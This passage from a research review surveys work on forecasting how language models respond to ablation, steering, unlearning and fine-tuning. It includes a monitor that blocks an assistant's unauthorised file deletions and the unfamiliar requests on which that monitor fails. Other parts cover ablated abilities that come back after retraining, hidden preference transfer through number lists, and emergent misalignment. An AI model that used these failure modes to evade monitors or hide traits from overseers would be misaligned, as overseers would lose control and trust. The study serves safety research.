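(The first row uses one sentence pattern, while the second averages over eight.) An error this large can change the predicted answer. If the correct name normally led by 1.5, simple addition would predict that it stays ahead after removing the name movers and backups, but the wrong name would take the lead.

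*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that certain measurements of the intact model can be too little to identify backups like those for the name movers. These measurements are each component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. For example, a model might have a main unit that outputs 1, a backup that outputs 0 until the main unit fails, and an unused unit that always outputs 0. Ablating the backup or the unused unit changes nothing while the main unit works, and the two differ only after the main unit is removed. The proof doesn't cover predictors that read the weights, which might show that the backup depends on the main unit.

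Gong and colleagues ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking identified the eight known backup heads among 141 heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best measure taken from the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC averaged only 0.40. The method works well here, but it requires researchers to already know which components to remove.

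### Is self-repair a switch or a steady response?

Self-repair would be easier to forecast if components responded gradually instead of switching on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components do respond gradually. They asked four open models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then gradually weakened the signal from these neurons. A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 replaces the signal with the one for the opposite answer.

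Many later components opposed the answer even in the intact model, and their opposition shrank as the signal weakened. Suppose such a component contributes −2 to the correct answer at a dose of 1, −0.5 at 0 and +1 at −1. A straight line through these points predicts −1.25 at a dose of 0.5. Someone who compared only the intact model with the full ablation might think the component had switched from hindering to helping, although its contribution changed at a constant rate throughout.

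Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two new doses with an R-squared between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. The size of the slopes also correlated with a measure calculated from the weights alone (rank correlations of 0.55–0.82). In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the same pattern.

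This suggests that forecasters can use a few partial edits to predict the effect of a full ablation. But the new doses lay between doses that Ahmad and colleagues had already measured, and the responses levelled off beyond −1. A line fitted only to mild edits might predict the effect of a severe one much less accurately. Their result also doesn't contradict the proof about dormant backups, which shows only that such backups are possible. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not follow the line.

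### How much do interactions matter to a forecast?

Whether the effect can be forecast this way depends on which edits the forecast has to cover. Erramilli measured 239 combinations of ablations of 13 heads in GPT-2 small and fitted formulas to some of them. A formula that added up the separate effects of three groups of heads (name movers, negative heads and backups) had a held-out R-squared of 0.752. Adding an interaction between the name movers and the negative heads raised this to 0.887. Adding one between the name movers and the backups instead raised it only to 0.774, although that interaction is large when both groups are missing entirely. Most of the tested combinations left part of each group in place, so the interaction seldom had much effect.

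Simple addition did much better on refusals. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli calculated one direction in each of eight layers by contrasting activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The edits added these directions in different combinations. The output was a score comparing the probabilities of four ways to begin a refusal with those of four ways to begin a helpful answer. Erramilli fitted the formulas to edits at strengths of 0.5 and 1, and the final test used new combinations at 0.75 on new prompts.

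An additive formula with 20 fitted numbers reached an R-squared of 0.983. Including interactions between every pair of layers took 48 numbers and raised the R-squared to 0.984, but didn't detectably reduce the average error. Qwen is much larger than GPT-2 small, so a larger model doesn't necessarily need a more complicated formula. But this test was easier in some respects, because the test strength lay between two familiar ones and the edits added similar directions instead of removing parts that can replace one another.

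An average score can also hide failures on the edits that matter most. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes "self-interventional learning", in which a system removes its own components, records the results and uses them to predict removals it hasn't tried. Despite the name, a separate statistical model learned from the records in these experiments. The artificial network had 24 components, including pairs that could replace each other and pairs that worked only together.

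The statistical model predicted the effects of untried pair removals more accurately when it had more measurements. As the number of measured pairs rose from 4 to 56, out of 276 possible pairs, its average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.629 to 0.883. In a related experiment, however, adding up the effects of single removals was more accurate than the statistical model, with an average error of 0.0039 compared with 0.0268, because most pairs didn't interact. On pairs chosen because they interacted, the statistical model was more accurate, with an error of 0.0278 compared with 0.0538 for addition.

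Even there, the evidence that measuring pairs helped is mixed. A version that learned only from single removals did better on those interacting pairs, with an error of 0.0208. Tomaszewski reports that the system with pair data identified many components that could replace each other, but didn't reliably identify those that worked only together. So even in a network of 24 components, a predictor can have a low average error and still miss an important kind of interaction.

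### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Steering a model towards one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in three open models. A language model judge scored about 128,000 steered responses from each model on every behaviour. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a reliable side effect.

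The side effects of steering aren't always symmetrical. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A common rule of thumb, which predicts side effects from the angle between two steering directions, can't predict these opposite effects because the angle is the same whichever behaviour one steers.

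Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects of steering using data from unsteered runs. They fitted a linear map that estimates how a change in one layer will appear a few layers later. They also trained a probe for each behaviour to recognise it from the later layer's activations. To predict how steering towards thoroughness affects the disclosure of uncertainty, they passed the thoroughness direction through the map and checked how far the result moved the uncertainty probe. Neither the map nor the probes explain how the model produces the behaviour.

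The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for directions whose effects the predictor had not seen. Each range spans the three models, and the test used the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect well.

| What the forecast uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of the behaviours | 0.07–0.10 |
| Angle between the steering directions | 0.14–0.28 |
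| Probes without the map between layers | 0.25–0.34 |
| Probes and the map | 0.35–0.39 |
| Average effect of other steering edits on each behaviour | 0.15–0.26 |
| Activations recorded during the actual edit | 0.33–0.45 |
| Measured side effects of the most similar direction | 0.47–0.52 |

The method beat the alternatives that don't require any steering, but its correlation was below 0.4, which leaves most of the ranking unexplained. It was more useful for predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. For the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. A simpler rule was better at predicting the size of a side effect: behaviours that changed a lot under other steering edits tended to change a lot under new ones.

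That rule uses scores of steered text and no activations, so someone with records of earlier steering edits could apply it without seeing inside the model. None of the comparisons tested a predictor that reads only unsteered responses. The comparison of written descriptions is a weak substitute, because it measures how similar two descriptions are, not how well a capable reader could predict the effects. Such a reader might do fairly well, since about 64% of the variation in side effects comes from responses becoming more elaborate or more terse, and a reader could guess many of those effects from common sense.

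### Forecasting whether steering will work

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predict whether steering will achieve its main purpose. Suppose an engineer steers a model towards using emojis, and a user asks it what machine learning is. The answer will contain no emojis if the steering is too weak, and may contain only emojis if it is too strong. The best strength varies a lot between concepts and prompts, so engineers usually have to try many strengths.

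Fan and colleagues' predictor forecasts whether steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. After the steered model has produced up to six tokens, the predictor runs the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the activations. The edit has therefore already begun when the predictor forecasts how the rest of the response will turn out. They trained and tested it on 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts.

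The predictor was scored by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three outcomes. With the more predictable of two methods for calculating steering directions, it scored about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.7 on new ones. A simpler predictor, given only the steering strength and the length of the steering vector, scored 0.50–0.64 on new concepts, 0.08 to 0.17 lower than the full predictor in the same settings. On familiar concepts the full predictor's advantage was less consistent, and in one of six settings the simpler predictor scored higher.

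This comparison also lacks a predictor that uses only the output, even though up to six tokens of steered text were available. The full predictor was best at detecting steering that was too strong, catching 87–93% of cases. Strong steering may already have garbled those first tokens, in which case a reader could notice it too. The result shows that early activations are useful for forecasting, but not that they are more informative than the first few words.

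### Reproducing a prompt edit from inside

A useful internal edit doesn't have to recreate the activations that a prompt edit would produce. Im and colleagues compared two ways of training a module to imitate the effect of adding or removing a user's suggestion. One trained the module to match the activations that the edited prompt would have produced, and the other trained it to match only the next-token probabilities.

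They measured how much of the difference between the two prompts' token probabilities each version removed on new examples. For the DeepSeek model, the version trained on probabilities removed 47.8% of the difference, and the version trained on activations removed 20.4%. For Gemma-4-E4B, the version trained on activations could increase the difference, although it matched the activations better. Some errors in the activations evidently affect the output much more than others, so a forecast that is accurate for most of the activations can still mispredict the behaviour.

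Researchers could train the module without understanding how the suggestion influenced the model, but they needed the model's token probabilities under both prompts. The training covered only one kind of suggestion, so it doesn't show that researchers could predict the internal equivalent of a new prompt edit.

### What the fits take for granted

A response map can forecast only combinations of the components on its list. Erramilli shows how much the choice of components matters using Tracr, a tool that turns short programs into transformers. One program detects the letter A followed by B. If the list includes the model's finished "AB" detector, an additive formula predicts the result perfectly. If it includes only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive formula explains about half of the variation in the same computation, and the formula also needs the product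 of the two.

For GPT-2 small, earlier research on the circuit supplied the list. The model has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Knowing the three groups reduced the search to 13 heads and three possible interactions between groups. The fitted formula doesn't explain what the heads do, but it benefited from the earlier research that had worked this out.

Researchers can sometimes search for interactions between components without understanding the mechanism. In a simulated system with 64 components and 2,016 pairs of them, Erramilli recovered the important interactions from 64 to 72 combined edits. This worked because only four effects in the system were nonzero. Nobody knows how often a language model's interactions are this sparse.

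Maps also depend on the prompts used to build them, because they average each component's effect over those prompts. If a component helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half, its average effect is zero, and the map will wrongly predict that ablating it won't change any answer.

The Qwen test is probably the clearest case of an accurate forecast without a mechanistic explanation, because it relied least on earlier explanations. Its directions came from a simple contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and no one had to identify a refusal circuit. But the map covers only those eight directions and how the model begins its reply, so an engineer would need new measurements to forecast the effect of pushing in a ninth.

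## Does a more accurate forecast lead to a better choice of intervention?

Engineers usually forecast the effects of interventions to choose one, but a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better choice. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, illustrates this with a choice between two routes. One always costs 1, while the cost of the other depends on travel conditions, summarised by a number x. A line fitted to past costs by least squares has a high R-squared, but a traveller relying on it would switch routes at x = 4. A line that fits the costs less well gives the correct switching point, about x = 1. A forecast error leads to the wrong choice only if it puts the second route's predicted cost on the wrong side of 1.

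*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. Erramilli built ObserverBench, a set of tests published as a preprint in September 2026, to measure this. Each test fixes the model, what the predictor may read, the available actions, the rule that turns forecasts into an action, and the loss, which measures how bad the action's result is. Every predictor is scored on the same held-out cases, separately for forecast error and for the loss of the chosen action. Without these fixed conditions, a lower loss might come from easier actions or a better decision rule instead of a better forecast.

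The evidence is narrow. One author, Erramilli, designed the tests and ran them on small models, using a few selected components and simple prompts. Erramilli set the main forecasts and choices before measuring their results, but did not register the plans with an independent party.

### Which errors can affect an edit?

Suppose an engineer wants to push some quantity inside a model to a chosen value, and relies on a predictor that estimates the quantity from the activations. Erramilli works out which errors matter when the true quantity z and the estimate ẑ are both linear formulas with a constant added:

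z(h) = b + β·h and ẑ(h) = b′ + β′·h

Here h is the list of activations, and β·h means multiplying each activation by its coefficient in β and adding up the results. The engineer starts from h₀ and can add only certain directions, the columns of a matrix B, in any amounts v. Every state the engineer can reach therefore has the form h₀ + Bv, and the predictor's error there is

z − ẑ = δ₀ + (β − β′)·Bv

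where δ₀ is the error at the starting point. The estimate is right at every reachable state exactly when δ₀ is zero and β − β′ is perpendicular to every allowed direction. Errors in any other direction make no difference.

In an invented example, a state has three activations, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the engineer can change only the first two. The true quantity is 2h₁ + h₂ + 3h₃, which equals 5 at the starting point (1, 0, 1). A predictor that uses 2 + 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ also gives 5. Its coefficient for h₃ is wrong, but it correctly forecasts that raising h₁ by 1 will bring the quantity to 7. A predictor that uses 1 + h₁ + h₂ + 3h₃ also gives 5 at the start, but it forecasts 6 after the same edit.

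The first predictor is safe to use only from this starting point. On a prompt where the third activation is 2, the true quantity starts at 8 but the estimate starts at 6. This condition is close to Marschak's maxim that a forecaster needs to know only what the planned policy affects. A good choice doesn't always require meeting the condition, because a traveller can misjudge how long a road will take and still be right to choose it.

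Small errors can persist even when the engineer keeps pushing until the estimate reaches the goal. Suppose the goal is 1, and the predictor starts at 0 when the true value is 0.2. The predictor also expects each unit of pushing to add 1, when it really adds 1.5. After one unit, the estimate is 1 and the engineer stops, but the true value is 1.7. Erramilli gives a formula for the true error left after T steps, meaning the goal minus the true value:

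pᵀê₀ − m₀ − ρ(1 − pᵀ)ê₀

The predictor estimates the initial error as ê₀ (here 1), and a fraction p of it remains after each step. The initial mismatch is m₀ (0.2), and ρ measures how much the true response differs from the expected one (0.5, because the true response is 50% larger). As pᵀ approaches zero, the result of the formula approaches −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7, an overshoot of 0.7.

Transformers are not linear, so Erramilli tested the formula on 12 small ones in which each edit had to pass through a trained layer. The formula's forecasts had a correlation of 0.952 with the actual final errors and got the sign right 96.0% of the time. In similar models, the quantity to control sometimes depended on whether two features occurred together. Including this interaction in the predictor reduced the error over the whole sequence of edits by 29.0% in those cases, but gave no reliable benefit in the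 others. Better prediction can therefore lead to better control, although the direction of the edits changed along with the predictor, so the gain can't be attributed to the predictor alone.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

An engineer can also estimate a quantity accurately without knowing which direction to push the model's activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three open models. At one end was the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text, such as true and false answers. Directions nearer the other end gave less weight to activations that vary a lot within each kind, which makes them better for telling the two kinds apart. The paper compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

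For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in averages did, even though the difference in averages was a much worse detector. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in averages, but a direction between the two steered better than either. Across layers, models and these two concepts, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best detector was in 59 of 60 cases.

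*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a medical task. Qwen2.5-7B read 400 patient cases and missed 79 of the 144 that needed urgent attention. A probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the best steering method corrected only 19 of the 79 misses and made the model miss 4 of the 65 urgent cases it had originally caught.

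The probe's score may overstate how well it detects urgency. Physicians had written 132 of the urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages, so a probe that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Whether an estimate is good enough depends on the action it has to guide. A clinic could still use a good probe to pass urgent messages to a nurse, even if nobody could use it to correct the model.

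### Edits with the same average effect

ObserverBench's main test uses the circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses between two names. The aim is to find a set of attention heads whose removal lowers the correct name's lead over the other name by a target amount, such as 1, on every prompt. The loss is the average distance between the actual drop and the target.

Erramilli fitted formulas to the average effects of removing 160 combinations of heads. He used each formula to forecast the effects of 320 new combinations, divided into ten sets of 32. For each set and each of three targets (0.5, 1 and 1.5), he picked the combination whose forecast was closest to the target and applied it to all the test prompts. The table compares a formula that adds up the effects of single heads with one that uses the three known groups of heads and the interactions between them.

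| | Single heads | Groups with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in forecasting average effects | 0.486 | 0.395 |
| Distance of the chosen edits' average effect from the target | 0.491 | 0.350 |
| Extra loss from variation between prompts | 0.525 | 0.666 |
| Total loss of the chosen edits | 1.016 | 1.015 |

Including interactions in the formula reduced the forecast error by 18.8% but left the loss almost unchanged. The edits chosen with the more accurate formula had average effects closer to the target, but their effects varied more from prompt to prompt.

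Suppose the target is 1. An edit that lowers the lead by 1 on every prompt has a loss of 0. Another edit lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the other half. Its average effect is also 1, but it misses by 1 every time, so its loss is 1. Erramilli separates the two sources of loss like this:

R = |μ − t| + J

R is the loss, μ is the edit's average effect, and t is the target. J is defined as the loss that remains after the first term, so the equation is true by definition, but it shows where the loss comes from. For the second edit, μ equals t, so J equals the whole loss of 1.

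J is never negative, but it can be zero even when an edit's effects vary. If the target were 3, the second edit would miss by 3 on half the prompts and by 1 on the other half. The average miss would be 2, the same as the distance from the average effect to the target, so J would be zero. Variation adds to the loss only when some effects fall short of the target and others overshoot it.

Better forecasts of the average effect would not have solved this problem. A predictor that knew every edit's average effect on the test prompts would have picked the best edit in only 3 of the 30 cases. Its loss would have been 0.927, compared with 0.749 for the best available choices.

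The average is enough for some other goals. Liu explains that when the loss from an action is a linear function of the unknown quantity, a decision-maker needs only that quantity's expected value. An engineer who wanted to lower the correct name's lead as much as possible on average could therefore rely on forecasts of average effects.

The average effect of ordinary steering also hides large differences between samples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested steering directions built from several types of prompt. All of them moved the average score the intended way, but 29–43% of samples moved the opposite way. An engineer who knew only the average would not expect so many samples to move the wrong way.

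### Forecasting the loss itself

One remedy is to forecast each edit's loss directly and choose the edit with the lowest forecast. Erramilli tried this with the same 160 combinations of heads but new sentence patterns. One formula forecast the average effect and another forecast the loss, and both could use every pair of heads. Forecasting the loss reduced the actual loss of the chosen edits from 1.076 to 0.833.

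But leaving the model unedited would have been better still. With no effect, it would have missed each target by the target's full size. The two targets in this test were 0.5 and 1, so the average loss would have been 0.750. The predictors did not have that option, so the test shows only that one of them chose better among edits that were mostly not worth making. GPT-2 also failed a preliminary check. It preferred the correct name on 86.7% of the unedited prompts, below the 90% that Erramilli had required.

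A further test corrected both faults by returning to sentence patterns on which GPT-2 was right 97.7% of the time and including doing nothing among the options. Choosing edits by their forecast loss now reduced the loss by 18.5%, from 1.093 to 0.891. Doing nothing had a loss of 1. The chosen edits' average effects were further from the target, which added 0.397 to the loss instead of 0.286, but variation in their effects added only 0.494 instead of 0.807.

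Erramilli used only a target of 1 here, because a pilot had suggested that forecasting the loss would work at that target. A later analysis tried the other targets on the same prompts. At a target of 1.5, forecasting the loss beat doing nothing by 28.6%. At 0.5, it led to choices with a loss 46.2% higher than doing nothing, even though doing nothing was one of the options. This is probably because picking the lowest of 31 forecasts tends to select edits whose loss the formula has underestimated. The loss of doing nothing always equals the target, so a rule could use that exact figure instead of a forecast.

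Forecasting the loss also led to better choices on Qwen2.5-7B, but by a smaller margin. The prompts listed pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later repeated one of the letters, and the model had to favour the matching colour. Erramilli measured all 256 combinations of eight heads, using half to fit the formulas and half to test them. Choices based on forecasts of the loss had a loss of 0.870, which was 8.9% lower than the 0.955 for choices based on forecasts of the average effect. Doing nothing had a loss of 1.727. At the largest of the three targets, the two kinds of forecast did about equally well.

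Including interactions between heads reduced the error in forecasts of average effects on Qwen from 0.121 to 0.040, a larger improvement than on GPT-2. But every formula used to choose edits on Qwen included interactions, so we don't know whether the better forecasts led to better choices. The test used only prompts on which Qwen clearly favoured the right answer over the two alternatives. Before that selection, the right answer was Qwen's most likely next token on only 24% of the prompts.

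A forecast of the loss is less flexible than a forecast of the average effect. An engineer who changes the target from 1 to 1.5 needs a new formula for the loss but can keep using the same map of average effects. Liu adds that training a predictor on the quality of the decisions it leads to can be less efficient than ordinary forecasting when the predictor's formula has the right form. Very different forecasts can lead to the same decision, so the result of a decision is weaker evidence of which forecast was right.

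Predicting the outcome that matters, in this case whether steering succeeds, can help in choosing an intervention. Fan and colleagues used their predictor to choose how strongly to steer. For each prompt and concept, they ranked the possible strengths by predicted chance of success, then tried up to 20 of them and stopped when one worked. This succeeded about 98% as often as an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. Wrong forecasts did little harm because the search could check each strength before accepting it, whereas in ObserverBench the predictor's first choice was final.

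### A perfect classifier with a limited budget

The choice may also be which of a model's actions to stop. In another ObserverBench test, a workspace assistant receives requests to read, delete or otherwise handle files. Each request appears twice, once with permission for that file and once with permission for a different one. A monitor scores the requests, and the system blocks the 10% with the highest scores, refers the next 10% for review and allows the rest. Half the requests lack permission, so even with a perfect monitor the system allows most violations. The loss penalises unauthorised deletions more than unauthorised reads, and also penalises unnecessary interventions.

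Some monitors use both the requested action and an activation of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the end of the prompt. "Severity" in the table is the known harm of the requested operation if it is unauthorized.

| What determines the score | Loss | Planned before the results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (allow every request) | 5.010 | Yes |
| Requested action alone | 3.176 | Yes |
| Activations, to detect violations | 3.334 | Yes |
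| Activations, to forecast the harm directly | 2.520 | Yes |
| Activations × severity | 2.155 | Yes |
| Prompt text × severity | 2.032 | No |
| Model's output scores × severity | 1.744 | No |
| Perfect judge | 1.740 | Yes |

The monitor that only detected violations had an AUROC of 1.000. Its loss was still higher than that of a monitor that had information about the requested action but not about whether the user had permission. The first monitor used much of its budget on minor violations, while the second at least concentrated on dangerous operations.

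Multiplying the monitor's score by severity improved the choice of where to intervene, reducing the loss from 3.334 to 2.155, even though the score separated unauthorised from authorised requests less well. The AUROC fell to 0.954 because some authorised requests for dangerous operations now ranked above unauthorised requests for mild ones.

Forecasting the harm directly from activations worked less well than detecting the violation and multiplying by its known severity. This qualifies the lesson from GPT-2, because when part of the loss is already known, using it in the calculation can be better than making a predictor learn it from examples.

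The monitor that used activations and severity also did badly on unfamiliar requests. Erramilli had left deletions and one prompt format out of its training. Its activation scores still separated violations from permitted requests within each group, but ran higher in some groups than in others. With a single cutoff, the monitor therefore intervened too rarely on requests that combined both unfamiliar features. On these requests, its loss was 5.007, compared with 3.059 for the monitor that saw only the requested action. AUROC within each group did not reveal this problem because it does not compare scores between groups.

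The comparison with the model's output matters most to the dispute over internals. The output monitor, which used the difference between Qwen's scores for "block" and "allow", performed almost as well as the perfect judge. The text monitor's performance was not reliably different from the activation monitor's. Erramilli added both monitors after seeing the original results, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the planned ones, but they show that anyone who could read the output scores did not need the activations.

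This result may depend on the prompt, which included a direct question about whether the request was authorised. In a check before the main test, Erramilli found that Qwen answered this question correctly every time. The output scores therefore contained almost all the information the monitor needed. Activations might add more in a task where the prompt doesn't request a verdict, or where the model has an incentive to give a false one.

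## Do a model's outputs show how it will respond to further training?

A model's outputs don't reliably show how it will respond to further training. Language models that give almost the same outputs can learn at different speeds, much as networks A and B gave different answers after the same training step. But people can often discover such a difference without examining internals, by briefly training a copy of the model and sampling from it. Knowing how the developers trained the model can also be enough to discover it.

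### Relearning a removed ability

The most direct evidence comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a trained model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs nearly matched. They trained a third, randomly initialized model the same way, so all three models were about equally bad at Korean.

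Lee and colleagues then trained each model on Korean for 500 steps. The model previously trained on Korean learned it significantly faster than the oracle, while the copy that started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. The same happened when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. The matching may have left small differences in output, but they matched both copies in the same way and only one learned quickly.

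The models' answers in Korean did not usefully predict this difference. A short training run would have revealed it, because it appeared early. Someone who knew which copy had started with Korean could also have guessed the result without knowing where in the weights any Korean remained.

However, unlearned models don't always relearn quickly. *UNO* (2025) reports a similar test on image generators. Models that had unlearned a type of handwritten digit recovered it less than a model retrained without that digit, but models that had unlearned a feature of celebrity faces recovered it more than a retrained model did.

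### Can activations forecast the recovery?

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tried to predict relearning from models' internals. They examined 398 published models in which eight unlearning methods had been used to remove facts about fictitious authors. They asked each model questions that pointed to an author without giving the name. When the model didn't produce the name, they used a lens to check whether the name was among the ten words closest to the activations in the middle and later layers. They scaled the results so that a model that had never been trained on the fictitious authors scored 0 and the original model scored 1. The median score was 0.69, so most of the models had kept much of the information that was missing from their answers.

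Song and colleagues then fine-tuned some of the models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. Models with higher activation-based scores took fewer steps to recover (rank correlation −0.70) and recovered more facts (0.35). The second correlation was still 0.33 after controlling for two behavioural scores, one for forgetting and one for general usefulness, so activations added some information that those scores lacked. But the correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed a behavioural test of forgetting, where a warning would be most useful.

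The lens also didn't help predict which facts would return. Its AUROC was 0.504, about the same as chance, compared with 0.582 for the probability the model had given to the right answer before relearning. Training models to score lower on the lens apparently made their knowledge harder for the lens to detect without removing it. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned rose from 28% to 39%.

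A measure based on editing activations tracked recovery better. Among models made to unlearn facts with one common method, those that scored as deeply changed on this measure recovered 2.5% of the facts, and those that scored as superficially changed recovered 80%. Song and colleagues did not compare either measure with the first few steps of relearning, which would be the obvious behavioural alternative.

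### Disturbing a network during training

Forecasting a response to training is possible only if the response depends more on the model than on chance. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, measured this on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 97. The study used 114 checkpoints, each a saved copy of the network and its optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights).

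To disturb training, Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and then restored it. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Three pairs of runs continued from each checkpoint, with the disturbance in one run of each pair. Both runs in a pair used the same examples in the same order, so only the disturbance could make them differ. The response was the difference between their losses on test questions after 500 steps, on a logarithmic scale.

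After Truong removed stable differences between training runs, responses varied much more between checkpoints (a variance of 0.1334) than between repeats from the same checkpoint (0.00945). The checkpoint therefore accounted for about 93% of the remaining variation. This share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000, when almost half of the variation came from the examples that happened to follow the checkpoint. This limits any forecast made from the checkpoint alone, even with full knowledge of the model's internals.

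Truong also computed fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint, such as how far each weight matrix relied on a few directions, how spread out the activations were, and the angle between the weights and the gradient. The overall size of the weights and the losses on training and test questions predicted most of the variation in these descriptors. The remaining variation still helped predict whether a checkpoint would respond more or less than others in its run, with a correlation of 0.33–0.46 on runs not used for fitting. The descriptors predicted this much better together than any one did alone.

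Two checkpoints with similar descriptors can respond differently to further training, even if the descriptor predicts responses perfectly within each run. Suppose the response is (d − 10)/10 in one run and (d − 13)/10 in another, where d is the descriptor's value. If a checkpoint from each run scores 12, the one from the first run will respond by 0.2 and the one from the second by −0.1.

Truong tested this by using the descriptors to pair checkpoints from different runs. The paired checkpoints' responses were 16.1% closer than those of pairs based only on weight size and the losses. But shuffling the descriptors' remaining information between runs did at least as well in 30% of trials, so the improvement is weak evidence that the descriptors identify equivalent checkpoints. The test could have missed a small real effect, since it reliably detected only signals about 7.7 times as strong as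 the one measured. Even a good match would have applied only to this disturbance and this length of training.

The checkpoints didn't have identical outputs, so the study doesn't directly test whether models that behave alike learn alike. Truong suggests measuring how a checkpoint responds to several small disturbances and using those responses to predict how it will respond to another. Nobody has tried this yet. It would be a behavioural method because it relies on what the network does after brief training.

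### Preferences hidden in numbers

Sometimes neither a model's outputs nor the training data give an obvious clue to how training will change the model. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it and tests it further. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any response that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, which makes it more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

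The effect can be hard to detect. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. The share of responses mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best setting, but only to 12.9% when they tested the model without the instructions that had preceded every training example. Someone who tested the model with different instructions might have missed the change. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

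*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student need the same starting weights, because otherwise they would not link the same number patterns to the same preference. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer without shared starting weights, and also when they trained all the weights. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small open models. Each student's gain is the increase in its probability of naming the animal over a control trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

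| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore did not require the teacher and student to start from the same model, but it was usually weak when they started from different ones. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, pairs that started from the same model had no consistent advantage.

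Tang and colleagues also compared two ways to forecast transfer within the same model. In the first, they extracted a direction from the teacher's activations and checked whether adding it to the student produced the preference. In the second, they measured how strongly the teacher expressed the preference. The internal measure correlated strongly with transfer, but they could no longer detect the correlation after controlling for the teacher's stated preference. In this case, the outputs were as useful as the internals and easier to obtain.

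The outputs were still not enough to predict every result. In the experiments with full probabilities, the teachers had acquired a preference for bears by training on invented documents. Teachers whose documents stated the preference at the beginning were about as biased as those whose documents stated it at the end, but they passed on much less of the bias. Predicting this difference required knowing what the teacher had been trained on.

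A model's internals can also reveal a change that sampling its outputs misses. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that student models trained on numbers generated by a steered teacher always learned something close to the steering direction, even when their outputs showed no sign of the teacher's preference.

### Forecasting a trait from activations

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Runjin Chen and colleagues found such directions in 2025 by comparing a model's activations under prompts to show a trait and prompts to suppress it. The directions predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change the model's personality, which is plausible because fine-tuning can act like steering the model along one of them.

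Controlling a trait with these directions is harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment that steered a model away from a misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice. Broad misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%, whereas removing the direction from the activations lowered it. The experiment trained one 7-billion-parameter model once per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

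Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, made forecasts before any training took place. They averaged the activations that a dataset produced in the untrained model, added a multiple of that average while the model answered questions, and treated the answers as a forecast of its behaviour after training. The data seemed unrelated to the preferences it taught. These are the percentages of answers from Qwen3-14B that named each favourite:

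| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
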